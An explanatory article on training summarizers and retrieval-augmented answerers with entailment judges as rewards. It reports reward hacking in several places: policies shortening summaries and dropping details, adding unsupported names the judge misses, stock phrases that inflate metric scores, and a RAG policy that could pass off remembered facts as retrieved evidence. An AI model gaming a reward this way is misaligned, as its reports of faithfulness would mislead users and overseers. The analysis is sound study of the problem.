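# Entailment judges as training rewards, and why rewarding faithfulness does not guarantee it

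## What an entailment judge is and how its score becomes a reward

An entailment judge is a model that decides whether one text supports another. Researchers in language processing have built such models since the mid-2000s and now use them to find claims in summaries and answers that are missing from the source. The judge's score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes text, receives a number for it, and becomes more likely to write text that earns high numbers. In 2023 researchers trained summarizers this way, and by 2026 others had applied similar scores to research notes, search steps and long answers. The training is meant to make a model keep to its sources. Whether it does depends on which texts the judge compares and how accurate its verdicts remain as the model learns to score higher.

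### From two texts to one number

The judge checks a hypothesis against a premise, which it treats as true. Suppose the premise is a line from a town newsletter: "The Harwick bridge opened in June 1931, and trams crossed it until 1958." This premise entails the hypothesis "Trams once ran over the Harwick bridge" and contradicts "The Harwick bridge opened in 1960." It neither entails nor contradicts "The Harwick bridge has a steel frame", a relation researchers call neutral.

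Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini gave entailment its working definition in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). As worded in a later round, *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, a premise T entails a hypothesis H if typically "a human reading T would infer that H is most likely ...". This standard is looser than logical proof. One text in the 2005 contest described a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis was that he died in 1993. He could in theory have died of his wounds in 1994, but the annotators still marked the pair as entailed. They were stricter about completeness, and rejected a pair if any part of the hypothesis went beyond the text.

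In the same contest, the annotators joined each short answer to its question to make a full sentence, such as "The Harwick bridge opened in 1931", and tested that sentence for entailment. They did this because "1931" on its own is not a statement, so nothing can entail it.

A natural language inference (NLI) classifier learns the task from labelled pairs. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) released 570,000 such pairs, enough for neural networks to become competitive. For each new pair, a typical classifier returns three probabilities that add up to one, which for the tram sentence might be 0.94 for entailed, 0.05 for neutral and 0.01 for contradicted. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking text against its source, used the source as the premise, the generated text as the hypothesis and the entailment probability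 as the score. Reinforcement learning can use that score, here 0.94, directly as the reward and push the model toward outputs that score higher.

Designers can also convert the score to 1 or 0 at a threshold, so that 0.94 becomes 1 and 0.3 becomes 0, or score each sentence separately and average the results. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) subtracts the probability of contradiction from that of entailment. The result is near zero for a claim the source never mentions and near minus one for a claim it denies. The plain entailment probability is near zero for both, so training on it does not favor a harmless addition over a contradiction.

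### Three kinds of judge

NLI classifiers take little compute to run. The one that Oukelmoun and colleagues use has 435 million parameters, fits in under a gigabyte of graphics memory and handles each pair in a single pass without generating text. *TRUE* found that accuracy fell once the source ran past about 200 words. The best methods also missed small errors, such as calling "philately" a French word when the source described it as the English version of one. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that crowd workers leave traces of the label in the hypotheses they write (negation, for instance, goes with contradiction), so a classifier trained on them can often guess the label without seeing the premise. If used as a reward, a classifier that relies on these traces would reward a model for its phrasing.

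Checkers are small judges trained to test a sentence or claim against a source passage. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes one with 770 million parameters. To train it, the researchers had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact in a claim followed only from two sentences together, then write versions with one of the two missing, so that the checker had to learn to detect the gap. On a benchmark of 13,000 claims, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected) of 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Running it on the benchmark cost 24 cents, against $107 for GPT-4. The checker gives no reasons for its judgments. It also reads each sentence alone and against one document at a time, so it can misjudge a sentence that opens with "he" or one that draws on two documents. Its accuracy means roughly one error in four, which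 is a high error rate for a judge used to train another model.

The third kind is a general language model instructed to act as a judge. It can follow a long rubric and explain its verdict. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe using the probability of the word "yes" as a graded reward, which is possible where the provider reveals token probabilities. This kind of judge is much more expensive. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no prose on the same 495 claims. Astra cost 8.93 dollars per thousand claims, and the other model cost just under 5 cents. A modest training run of 1,000 steps, with 512 answers per step and ten claims per answer, needs about five million verdicts. At those prices, they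 would cost about 46,000 dollars with Astra and 245 dollars with the other model.

The two models were almost equally accurate, at 73.8% and 73.3%, but the cheaper one accepted 23% of the unsupported claims, while Astra accepted 14%. For a reward, the rate of accepting unsupported claims matters more than overall accuracy, because each wrong acceptance teaches the model being trained to make such claims, whereas a wrong rejection wastes some of the training signal.

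Prompted models have their own weaknesses. Oukelmoun and colleagues list a preference for the judge's own writing, invented reasons for verdicts, and results that are hard to reproduce. Larger or more expensive models are not reliably better judges either. Across the eight models in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), cost per verdict varied 49-fold and did not predict accuracy. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter judge got 156 of 300 claims right, while a 9-billion-parameter judge from the same family got 186 right. The larger model did worse largely because it more often answered that it lacked the information to decide.

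### Faithful, factual and correct

"Faithful" has two meanings in this field, and both are easy to confuse with "true". A text has source faithfulness if the source it was given supports every claim in it. Written reasoning has reasoning faithfulness if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Factuality means agreement with the facts of the world, whatever the source says. Answer correctness is narrower and requires only that the final answer to the question is right, even if the sentences around it are false.

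Suppose that the newsletter misprinted the date, and that the Harwick bridge actually opened in 1932 and has a steel frame. A user gives a model the newsletter and asks what year the bridge opened. Each response below has only one of the four properties.

| Response | What produced the answer | Property |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in June 1931. Answer: 1931." | A hint in the user's message; the newsletter played no part | Source faithfulness |
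| "I don't know the date, so I am guessing from the timber frame. Answer: 1925." | That guess | Reasoning faithfulness |
| "The frame is steel, and steel can rust. Answer: it is a steel bridge." | A remembered phrase; the remark about rust played no part | Factuality |
| "The frame is timber, and all timber bridges date from 1932. Answer: 1932." | The model's memory of the date | Answer correctness |

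An entailment judge with the newsletter as premise tests only the first property. It would reject "The bridge has a steel frame", which is true, and accept "The bridge opened in June 1931", which is false. *TRUE* deliberately requires support from the source regardless of real-world truth, partly because truth in general is much harder to settle. As a result, a strict judge penalizes unsupported additions even when they are accurate and useful. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) separates intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. It cites research on summaries in which more than half of the unsupported names and other entities were factually right, and some of these gave the reader useful background.

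The last row of the table shows the usual problem with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such a reward gives a guess with invented reasoning the same score as a careful derivation when both end in the right answer.

### Four links that a reward might test

Many systems have the model write a note before it answers, an intermediate text that records the evidence it found. Between the source and a trustworthy answer there are then four links:

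- The source supports the note.
- The note supports the answer.
- The answer is true.
- The note, or the reasoning, produced the answer.

Entailment judges suit the first two because both involve comparing one text with another. A designer needs a reference answer or other evidence about the world to test whether the answer is true. The last link concerns what happened inside the model, so comparing finished texts cannot settle it. Testing it requires an intervention, such as altering the note and checking whether the answer changes.

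A reward for one link leaves the other three untested. If the note reads "opened June 1931" and the answer is 1931, the newsletter supports the note and the note supports the answer, but the answer is false. The model could instead make up a note that reads "opened 1932" and answer 1932, which is true and supported by the note, but the evidence is invented. A model can also satisfy the first three links by settling on an answer first and then writing a note to fit it, in which case the note has no effect on the answer.

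### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common method for turning such scores into training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt. The judge scores each one, and GRPO converts the scores into advantages:

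$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Suppose the policy writes four notes about the bridge and the judge gives them 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.316, so the advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The update makes the wording of the first two notes more probable and that of the last two less probable, in proportion to their advantages. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change. Some programs, including the one in Hugging Face's course on the method, divide by the sample standard deviation instead, which gives ±1.10 and ±0.55 here and the same ranking.

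The formula uses only the differences between scores within the group. If the judge gives all four notes the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If the scores are 0.54, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.46, the advantages are the same as before, although the judge now barely distinguishes the notes. Dividing by the standard deviation scales up differences of a few hundredths, which may be noise or a quirk of phrasing, until they affect training as much as large ones. The formula also doesn't account for whether the judge was right. If the note that scored 0.9 contains an invented claim that the judge missed, that claim still receives the largest advantage of the four.

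### The KL penalty

Many training setups also charge the policy for changing too much. The KL penalty (after Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) compares the policy with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the combined goal as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]$$

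where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $\pi_\theta$ the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the price of moving away. In practice, programs often estimate the penalty token by token, as $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-probabilities. If the reference model gave a word a probability of 0.05 and the policy now gives it 0.5, the difference is 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.04 the word costs 0.09 of reward. GRPO in its original form subtracts the penalty in the training objective and leaves the reward itself alone. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the penalty is there to prevent the policy from exploiting the reward, but some recent projects drop it.

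*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from the known result that the policy that best satisfies this goal gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Two outputs with equal rewards therefore keep the same odds relative to each other as before training. Suppose the reference model writes a sound note 30% of the time, a bad note that the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the time, and a note that the judge rejects 60% of the time. With a reward of 1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection and $\beta$ at 0.5, the shares become 62%, 21% and 17%. Sound notes still outnumber wrongly accepted ones three to one, but the model writes wrongly accepted notes about twice as often as before, despite the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

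Graded scores can do worse. If the judge gives the bad note 1.0 and the sound one 0.9, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the odds shift by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, so odds of three to one in favour of the sound note become roughly five to two against it. The penalty slows the policy's movement in every direction alike, regardless of which accepted outputs deserved their reward.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without learning the behaviour it was meant to teach. Wang and colleagues distinguish the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, from the proxy that stands in for it. Hacking occurs when training shifts probability toward outputs that score well on the proxy but worse on the true objective. The model doesn't need to intend this, because the update rule raises the probability of any output that scored above its group's average.

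This is why a judge can do well on a benchmark and still fail as a reward. A benchmark measures accuracy only on the text collected for it. A judge might get 95% of 10,000 ordinary outputs right but accept all ten that open with "According to the source" and go on to an invented claim. Those ten mistakes lower its benchmark score by a tenth of a percentage point. But a policy that writes such an output once in a thousand tries, and writes 512 answers per step, will produce one about every second step. Whenever such an output scores above the rest of its group, training makes the pattern a little more common, so it appears in more of the later groups and earns more reward. If it grows to half of everything the policy writes, the unchanged judge will be wrong at least half the time.

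The policy can also produce text unlike anything in the judge's training data. Pan and colleagues note that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length, so a learned reward has to extrapolate as the policy moves into unfamiliar text, and even small changes in wording can shift its scores. Wang and colleagues similarly write that high scores track real quality early in training but later reflect superficial features, in kinds of text that the judge's data barely covered.

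In a small model that Li and colleagues could observe completely, training amplified some wrongly accepted answers and suppressed others, and the judge's overall false-positive rate (the share of bad outputs it accepts) was the weaker predictor of the outcome. The reward rises both when the policy improves and when it finds a flaw in the judge, so researchers can't distinguish the two from the reward curve alone. They need human readers or a held-out judge, one not used for reward during training. A held-out judge helps only to the extent that it doesn't share the first judge's mistakes.

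## A summarizer rewarded when its article entails the summary

Two teams brought entailment scores into the training of summarizers in 2018. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes a model from Haoran Li's team whose reward was the entailment score of its own summary. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, scored each sentence of a generated summary with an entailment classifier and averaged the results. The classifier used the human-written summary as its premise. Using the article itself worked less well, probably because the classifiers of the time had never trained on premises that long. Very short sentences got misleadingly high scores, so Pasunuru and Bansal multiplied the reward by the length of the generated summary divided by the length of the human-written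 one. The average entailment score rose slightly, from 27.2% to 29.0%.

A human-written summary is a poor premise if it is unfaithful to its article. XSum, a widely used collection of about 200,000 BBC articles, takes the opening sentence of each article as the summary and the remaining sentences as the source. The opening sentence often contains a name or a figure that the rest never repeats. Earlier research found that the source entailed only 20% of these summaries, and a model that learns to imitate them also learns to add details that the source doesn't contain. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, chose XSum for this reason and used the article as the premise, so their training needed no human-written summaries once reinforcement learning began.

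### The reward and its two settings

The judge was an 11-billion-parameter classifier from the *TRUE* comparison, which reads an article and a summary and outputs "1" for entailed or "0" for not entailed. The policy was a T5 model, in its largest version also 11 billion parameters, that had already learned to summarize from XSum in the ordinary supervised way. For an article $x$ and a summary $y$, the total reward was

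$$r = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailed} \mid x, y) + \alpha\,\log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{SL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi^{\mathrm{SL}}$ is the supervised model and $\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}$ the policy. The second term is the KL penalty. The policy receives the entailment term only at the last token, because the judge needs a complete summary, and the training algorithm has to work out which of the earlier words earned or lost it.

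Because of the logarithm, a summary with an entailment probability of 0.9 gets a reward of about −0.1, one at 0.5 gets −0.7 and one at 0.01 gets −4.6. Going from 0.01 to 0.1 raises the reward as much as going from 0.1 to 1, so the reward penalizes clear failures most heavily.

The weight $\alpha$ was 0.1 in one setting and 0.2 in the other. Dividing the formula by $1-\alpha$ gives the effective penalty for moving away from the supervised model, which is 0.11 for $\alpha$ = 0.1 and 0.25 for $\alpha$ = 0.2. The optimal policy, which real training only approaches, makes each summary's probability proportional to its probability under the supervised model times its entailment probability raised to the ninth power (for $\alpha$ = 0.1) or the fourth (for $\alpha$ = 0.2). If the judge gives one summary 0.9 and another 0.45, the odds in favour of the first are 512 times their value under the supervised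 model when $\alpha$ = 0.1, and 16 times when $\alpha$ = 0.2.

The looser setting also used a higher sampling temperature, 1 instead of 0.3, which makes the generated words more varied. When Roit and colleagues changed $\alpha$ and temperature separately, lowering $\alpha$ and raising the temperature each increased the entailment score and reduced word overlap with the human-written summaries, so the difference between the two settings reflects both changes.

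### The judge's verdict and the readers'

The table shows results for the largest model. The judge scored the full test set, and human raters read summaries of 100 articles from that set.

| Training | Entailed, by the judge | Question-based score | Length in words | Attributable, by raters | Has the main idea, by raters | Concise, by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 41.1 | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
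| Supervised, filtered data | 74.5% | 43.0 | 20.7 | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha$ = 0.2 | 83.2% | 48.4 | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 94.7% | 54.8 | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

The rise from 63.9% to 94.7% proves little by itself, since the same judge gave the reward and measured the result. The question-based score Q² is a better check because it played no part in training, and it rose by almost 14 points. It compares answers drawn from the summary with answers that a second model finds in the article.

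The human ratings are the strongest evidence. Three people judged whether the article supported everything in each summary, and they were told to answer "no" for even a slight deviation. The share of positive answers rose from 27.3% to 56.6%, each with a margin of error below six percentage points. The same raters accepted only 23.6% of XSum's own summaries.

The "filtered data" row comes from a simpler use of the same judge. Roit and colleagues discarded the 40% of training pairs in which the judge found no entailment and repeated the supervised training on the rest. Attribution rose by four points, which is within the margin of error and much less than the gain from using the judge as a reward.

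However, XSum left much more room for improvement than TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries by their own writers, where the judge already accepted 94.1% of the supervised model's output. On TL;DR, the reward raised this to 99.4%, increased the question-based score from 74.3 to 77.6, and shortened the summaries by about one word.

The judge was 37 points more lenient than the raters before the summarizer was trained on XSum and 38 points more lenient afterward. Scores rose by 31 points with the judge and 29 points with the raters. The judge's greater leniency partly reflects the raters' strict instructions. Judging whether an article supports its summary is also hard for people, and all three raters agreed on only 60% of the summaries.

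### Shorter summaries

Training in the looser setting shortened the average summary from 22 words to 18. An entailment reward makes this likely, because leaving something out never counts as an error. Suppose the summary reads "The Harwick bridge opened in June 1931 and carried trams until 1958." If the source entails the whole sentence, it also entails either half. Each added claim, however, could make the summary unsupported. If a model gets each detail right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a summary with four details is fully supported 66% of the time and one with two details 81% of the time.

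To see how the wording changed, Roit and colleagues followed the summaries of 200 articles through training in the tighter setting and picked 60 for which the judge's verdict had flipped, mostly from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or a cause. For example, one early summary reported two arrests on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy's death at a water park, and the later one mentioned the arrests but not the suspected crime. In 13, the wording had become broader, as when two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". The main claim changed in 16, and a person or thing changed in 8. Some summaries were counted in more than one category.

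The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of the human-written ones, while its entailment score climbed. Roit and colleagues describe this as hacking the reward. In the same setting, the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed length only slightly. One explanation they offer is that a larger supervised model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, so the KL penalty for writing them is higher. Lowering the sampling temperature to stabilize training made the small model usable, and its summaries then averaged 17.7 words.

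For the largest model, the raters mostly liked the shorter summaries. They found the main idea in 78% of them, up from 62%, and called 61% concise, up from 35%. But a summary failed the conciseness question if it contained any detail that wasn't central to the article, and none of the four questions asked whether a useful fact was missing. The evaluation shows that the summaries usually kept the main point, but it doesn't measure what readers lost when the policy removed the place, the date or the charge.

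Later designs penalize omission. In evaluation, *ScholarSum* (2026) multiplies the MiniCheck checker's score by a brevity penalty, which leaves a fully supported summary with 37% of its score if it is half as long as the human-written one. This penalty depends on word count, so padding would also satisfy it. Two rewards from November 2026, both for models that summarize the running history of an AI agent, measure content instead. *SUMONE* (2026) hides parts of the history and tests how well a model can reconstruct them from the summary. A judge scores how much of the reconstruction the original supports and how much of the original the reconstruction recovers, and a separate term penalizes length. *MaxIM* (2026) rewards both consistency and sufficiency (whether the summary retains enough information), and gives consistency the smaller weight so that it can't dominate.

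### Errors that the judge accepts

By majority vote, the raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries from the looser setting, which had the best results. In 28 of these, the policy had added a local detail that the article lacked, usually a name, a number, a place or a person's role. One article mentioned a man named Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. He had in fact been an ambassador, so the addition drew on something true but was still unfaithful to the article. Of the other rejected summaries, five contradicted the article and five contained larger inventions.

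The judge had accepted most of the 28. Roit and colleagues suspect that it used facts from its own training as if they were in the article. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, measured this effect in a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They gave it Wikipedia articles rewritten to support a false claim, then compared its scores for that claim and for the true one, which the text did not support. It scored the unsupported claim higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were accurate. A judge that does this partly rewards factuality, when it should test only whether the summary is faithful to the article.

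Reinforcement learning can't correct such errors. If the summary with the ambassador scores as well as one without, training doesn't change their relative odds, and the supervised model had learned from XSum to add this kind of detail. The KL penalty then works against faithfulness because it keeps the policy close to that model, whose summaries the raters accepted only 27% of the time.

The following counts are derived from the published percentages and assume, for simplicity, that the judge accepted every summary the raters accepted and that the 100 articles represent the whole test set. Out of 100 summaries by the supervised model, the judge rejected 36, rightly accepted 27 and wrongly accepted 37. After training, it rejected 5, rightly accepted 57 and wrongly accepted 38. Training removed most of the errors the judge could detect and left the number it missed almost unchanged. The judge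 did not change, but its false-positive rate rose from about 50% to 88% because there were fewer bad summaries.

Even so, the raters accepted 57 in 100 summaries. They would have accepted about 40 if training had only replaced the summaries the judge rejected with ones it accepted, in their original proportions. The shorter summaries probably explain part of the difference, because a policy that mentions fewer names and places also drops some unsupported ones that the judge would have accepted. The judge's graded score may explain another part, if summaries with undetected errors tended to score slightly lower than sound ones.

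### Training on two metrics at once

A second judge might catch errors that the first misses. In May 2026, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson tested this idea in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, using two metrics that need little compute. SBERTScore finds the article sentence closest in meaning to each summary sentence and averages the similarities. SummaC runs an entailment classifier on every pair of article sentence and summary sentence and combines the results into one score.

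The method trains on preferences between summaries instead of a numerical reward. For each article, the model writes two summaries that differ only slightly, such as the two most probable ones it can find. The pair enters the training set only if both metrics rate the same summary higher, a filter that removed 27% to 37% of the pairs. Because the two summaries are so alike, style and structure have little influence on which one is preferred. The model then trains by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred summary relative to the other without a separate reward model.

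Ye and colleagues tested four models, all old by 2026 standards, and measured the results mainly with AlignScore, an entailment-based metric they had not trained on. On XSum, the scores changed as follows.

| Model | Parameters | AlignScore before | AlignScore after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 406 million | 61.9 | 86.6 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 59.7 | 75.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 3 billion | 86.1 | 88.7 |
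| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 7 billion | 82.5 | 83.2 |

Scores from FactCC, another entailment classifier not used in training, also rose for all four. The labels mattered, since BART gained only 0.1 points when it trained on similar pairs under a fixed rule that always preferred its most probable summary. BART is not much larger than the 220-million-parameter model that collapsed under the entailment reward, yet Ye and colleagues never saw a collapse when training on labeled pairs. In their early attempts to use metric scores directly as rewards, models often collapsed unless both the model and the metric were large.

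The benefit of requiring agreement was less consistent. Compared with training without the filter, adding it raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 combinations of model, dataset and method of making pairs, and lowered it in five. For BART on XSum, using both metrics without the filter did slightly worse than SummaC alone (78.5 against 79.7), and adding the filter raised the score to 86.6.

The summaries again lost detail. When GPT-4o mini compared overall quality, it preferred the supervised model's summaries to the newly trained model's in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, mostly citing their greater detail. Ye and colleagues consider many of these details unnecessary and note that leaving them out lowers the risk of error. Neither training metric could have discouraged the omissions, because both measure only whether the article supports the sentences in the summary.

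AlignScore shares some weaknesses with SummaC. When Ramprasad and Wallace added stock phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries, both metrics gave higher scores, although the phrases contain no facts. In one case, adding the claim that the summary matched the document raised AlignScore from 0.33 to 0.76. SummaC also did not score summaries higher after people corrected the errors in them. Because the two metrics can make the same mistake, a gain on AlignScore after training on SummaC is weaker evidence than a gain in human readers' ratings, though nothing suggests that BART learned to write stock phrases.

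### Errors that several judges share

Combining judges reduces errors that they make independently. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this on the task of Roit and colleagues. They trained entailment judges that differed only in their random seeds, combined them in groups of five, and used each group to reward an XSum summarizer. The groups helped little on XSum, although such groups had clearly helped on two other tasks, one of them summarizing Reddit posts for overall quality. Under the combined reward, as under each single judge, summaries quickly became shorter and fewer of them contained numbers. All five judges gave high scores to short, vague summaries, so averaging their scores did not correct this shared error.

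Judges from different companies are more varied than five copies with different seeds, but they also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 entailment problems to nine language models from seven families and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people per problem. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For $k$ judges with average correlation $\rho$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

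$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

which gives 2.2 for the nine models. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.6 votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the problems and its best single member on 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 problems, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

When Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer, they were still wrong 9% of the time, so an agreement filter that kept only their unanimous verdicts would leave those errors in the training set. SBERTScore and SummaC work differently from each other and often disagree, so they may share fewer errors than nine language models do. Variety helped in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where adding five open-weight judges to six frontier models raised the panel's worth from 1.9 independent votes to 3.8 on a set of preference comparisons.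 The frontier models were more accurate than the open ones, but their errors were more alike, even across companies.

Adding more judges doesn't help detect errors that all of them share, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose every judge overrates summaries with an added job title by 0.2. Accurate judges would give the same scores if such summaries really were better by 0.2. No calculation on the scores, including any measure of disagreement, can distinguish the two cases without further assumptions or a measure of quality from outside the group. A single stronger judge is an imperfect substitute, because random noise in its scores looks exactly like an error that all the other judges share. Roit and colleagues used human raters as an outside measure, but Ye and colleagues had none, so we don't know how much of BART's 25-point gain readers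 would confirm.

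## EviNote-RAG: research notes scored by whether they support the answer

Unlike a summarizer, which is given its source, a system that answers questions often has to find one first. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine supplies passages and a language model answers from them. By 2025, several teams were using reinforcement learning to train models to decide what to search for and when to stop. *EviNote-RAG* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had the model write a note between searching and answering, and used an entailment judge to reward notes that supported the correct answer. The judge receives the note and the correct answer but not the passages, so its score does not depend on whether the note reports them accurately.

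### Search, note, answer

Dai and colleagues built on Search-R1, a system that trains a model to search and rewards it only for the right answer. They saw two weaknesses in answering straight from search results. Much of the text is irrelevant, and when a question requires facts from several articles, a mistake about one carries over to the next. In one of their examples, Search-R1 was asked who wrote "Knockin' on Heaven's Door". The results named Bob Dylan as the writer, but one passage presented the song as a Guns N' Roses piece, and Search-R1 answered "Guns N' Roses".

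The policy in EviNote-RAG is Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It reasons about the question and sends a query to a search engine that covers a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. It then writes a note on the retrieved passages in a section tagged as a summary. It can search up to five times before giving a short answer. On the song question, its note collected the statements about Dylan, and it answered correctly.

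Under the instructions, the model should take notes as a person might, keeping only what helps answer the question. It should mark key information with an asterisk and uncertain information with a hyphen, and write plainly when the passages contain nothing useful. A note about the Harwick bridge might read "* The bridge opened in June 1931. - Another passage may refer to a different bridge."

### The Evidence Quality Reward

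The judge is a version of DistilBERT, a classifier with 144 million parameters, about a third of the size of the one that Oukelmoun and colleagues use. Its premise is the last note the model wrote. Its hypothesis is a claim that states the correct answer, which comes from the training data. The probability of entailment is the Evidence Quality Reward:

$$R_{\mathrm{EQR}} = P(\text{entailed} \mid \text{last note},\, h)$$

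Dai and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the largest planet in the solar system?" The hypothesis $h$ is "Jupiter is the answer to 'What is the largest planet in the solar system?'" The note "Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system" gets a high score, while "Jupiter is a planet in the solar system" gets a low one because it doesn't say that Jupiter is the largest. Scoring only the last note saves computation, and the judge needed only one graphics processor while 15 others trained the policy.

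Dai and colleagues often describe this reward as a test of whether the note supports "the final answer", but their formula uses the known correct answer, which differs from the model's answer whenever the model is wrong. Suppose the model writes that Saturn is the largest planet and answers "Saturn". A judge that tested support for the model's own answer would give this note a high score, while the published formula gives it a low one. If the model instead writes that Jupiter is the largest planet and still answers "Saturn", the formula gives the note a high score, although the note contradicts the answer. Using the correct answer prevents the model from earning the reward with a wrong note that supports its wrong answer. However, the reward then tests the second of the four links, the one from note to answer, only when the model's answer is right.

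The policy also writes the premise (the note), whereas the summarizers of Roit and colleagues wrote the hypothesis (the summary), which favored leaving things out. Adding a statement to a premise rarely undoes an entailment, so this reward gives the policy no reason to leave things out and some reason to assert more. One advantage is that all the answers in a GRPO group share the same fixed hypothesis, so if its wording alone biases the classifier toward "entailed", every score in the group rises, and subtracting the group's mean removes most of the effect.

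### When a wrong answer earns more than a right one

The full reward combines the judge's score with checks on the answer and the format:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + R_{\mathrm{EQR}} & \text{right answer, valid format} \\ 0.1 + R_{\mathrm{EQR}} & \text{wrong answer, valid format, notes with proper marks} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A valid format requires the prescribed tags, including at least one note and an answer. An answer counts as right only if it exactly matches the reference. The marks for key and uncertain information affect the reward only when the answer is wrong, and the reward does not depend on whether the items marked with a hyphen are actually uncertain.

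The judge's score can reach 1, so a wrong answer with a perfect note earns 1.1. A right answer whose note scores 0.05 earns 1.05. The wrong answer earns more whenever its note scores more than 0.9 higher than the right answer's note. This requires the wrong answer's note to score close to 1 and the right answer's close to 0, but entailment classifiers often produce such extreme scores.

Rewarding wrong answers this generously partly makes up for the strictness of exact matching. If the reference is "1931", the answer "June 1931" counts as wrong, but a good note still earns credit from the judge. When all the policy's answers to a question are wrong, partial credit also lets it learn to prefer the note that came closest to the answer. Dai and colleagues intended the smaller reward to guide the model early in training, when it still got many questions wrong.

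The low score for some right answers is harder to defend. If a search finds nothing useful and the model notes this, as its instructions require, the note cannot entail the correct answer. If the model then answers correctly from memory, its reward is little more than 1, but it could get nearly 2 by writing the remembered fact into the note as if it were evidence.

### Notes written from memory

The judge receives only the last note and the claim about the correct answer. No part of the reward uses the retrieved passages, so the first of the four links, from source to note, is untested. A note can therefore earn full marks even if the policy wrote it from memory or attributed the right answer to a passage that never mentioned it. The policy could even copy the form of the claim and write "Jupiter is the answer to" followed by the question, since any text entails itself.

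This shortcut requires a model that already knows the answer and a search that fails to find it, and both are common. Before any training and without search, the 7-billion-parameter model exactly matched the reference answer for 13% of questions from Natural Questions and 22% from HotpotQA, the two benchmarks closest to its later training data. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Search and Refine During Think*, measured failed searches in AutoRefine, a similar system with a 3-billion-parameter model. Late in training, the retrieved passages still lacked the correct answer in about 30% of searches for single-fact questions and in nearly half of those for questions that needed several facts.

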